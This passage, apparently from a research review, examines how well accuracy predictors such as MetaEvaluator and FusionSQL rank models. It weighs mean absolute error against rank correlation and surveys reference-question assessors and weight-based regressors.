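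How often this happens depends on whether the errors go in the same direction. If both predictions are 4 points too high, the order stays correct. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with an MAE of 3.76 points, A ranks above B about 33% of the time. A correlation of 0.8 between the errors lowers that to about 16%. With independent errors and the 7.47-point MAE for unfamiliar architectures, the rate is 41%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

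Gaps of this size are common. On FusionSQL's synthetic data, the five main models had accuracies of 77.2%, 74.6%, 70.3%, 66.1% and 63.0%, so adjacent models differed by only 2.6 to 4.3 points.

The MetaEvaluator team reports MAE but no rank correlation, so we don't know how well it orders models. FusionSQL's results are a reason for caution, because Pham and colleagues report errors below 6 points but Pearson correlations of only 0.53 to 0.70 between predicted and true accuracy. A straight line fitted to such predictions would explain only 28% to 49% of the variation in accuracy, although they call the correlations strong. The MetaEvaluator team could test ranking by computing the rank correlation between its existing predictions and the true accuracies, separately for each target.

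### Other ways to tell a regressor about the model

A context vector is one way to describe a model. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) uses the model's right and wrong answers on a small set of reference questions. Its predictor, called a generic assessor, combines these results with a numerical representation of a new question to estimate the chance that the model will answer it correctly. Averaging the estimates over a dataset would give a predicted accuracy. The method needs no access to the model's features, and a new model has to answer only the reference questions.

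They tested the generic assessor on 30 language models from several providers and on a series of OpenAI models. When the new questions came from the same distribution as the old ones, it did about as well as separate assessors fitted to each model using many more questions. Choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as the more elaborate methods they tried. But every kind of assessor, including the separate ones, did much worse on questions from a different distribution, so sharing one assessor between models was not the main difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) also presents both options, fitting an assessor to one system or building one that generalizes across systems.

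Other researchers predict accuracy from the network's weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes methods that compress all the weights into a short vector and fit a regressor on it, without any data from the task. The regressors in *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) range from ones based on simple statistics of the weights to networks that treat the model as a graph. That paper scores them by Kendall's rank correlation, a suitable measure for choosing between models.

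A regressor that uses only a model's weights has the same limitation as source accuracy, since it predicts the same accuracy for that model on every target. For example, *Diffusion-Based Neural Network Weights Generation* (2024) used an accuracy predictor to pick the best of many generated networks, which worked for familiar datasets but not for unseen ones. MetaEvaluator uses both the model and the target, so it could in principle predict that one network will lose more accuracy than another on the same new data.
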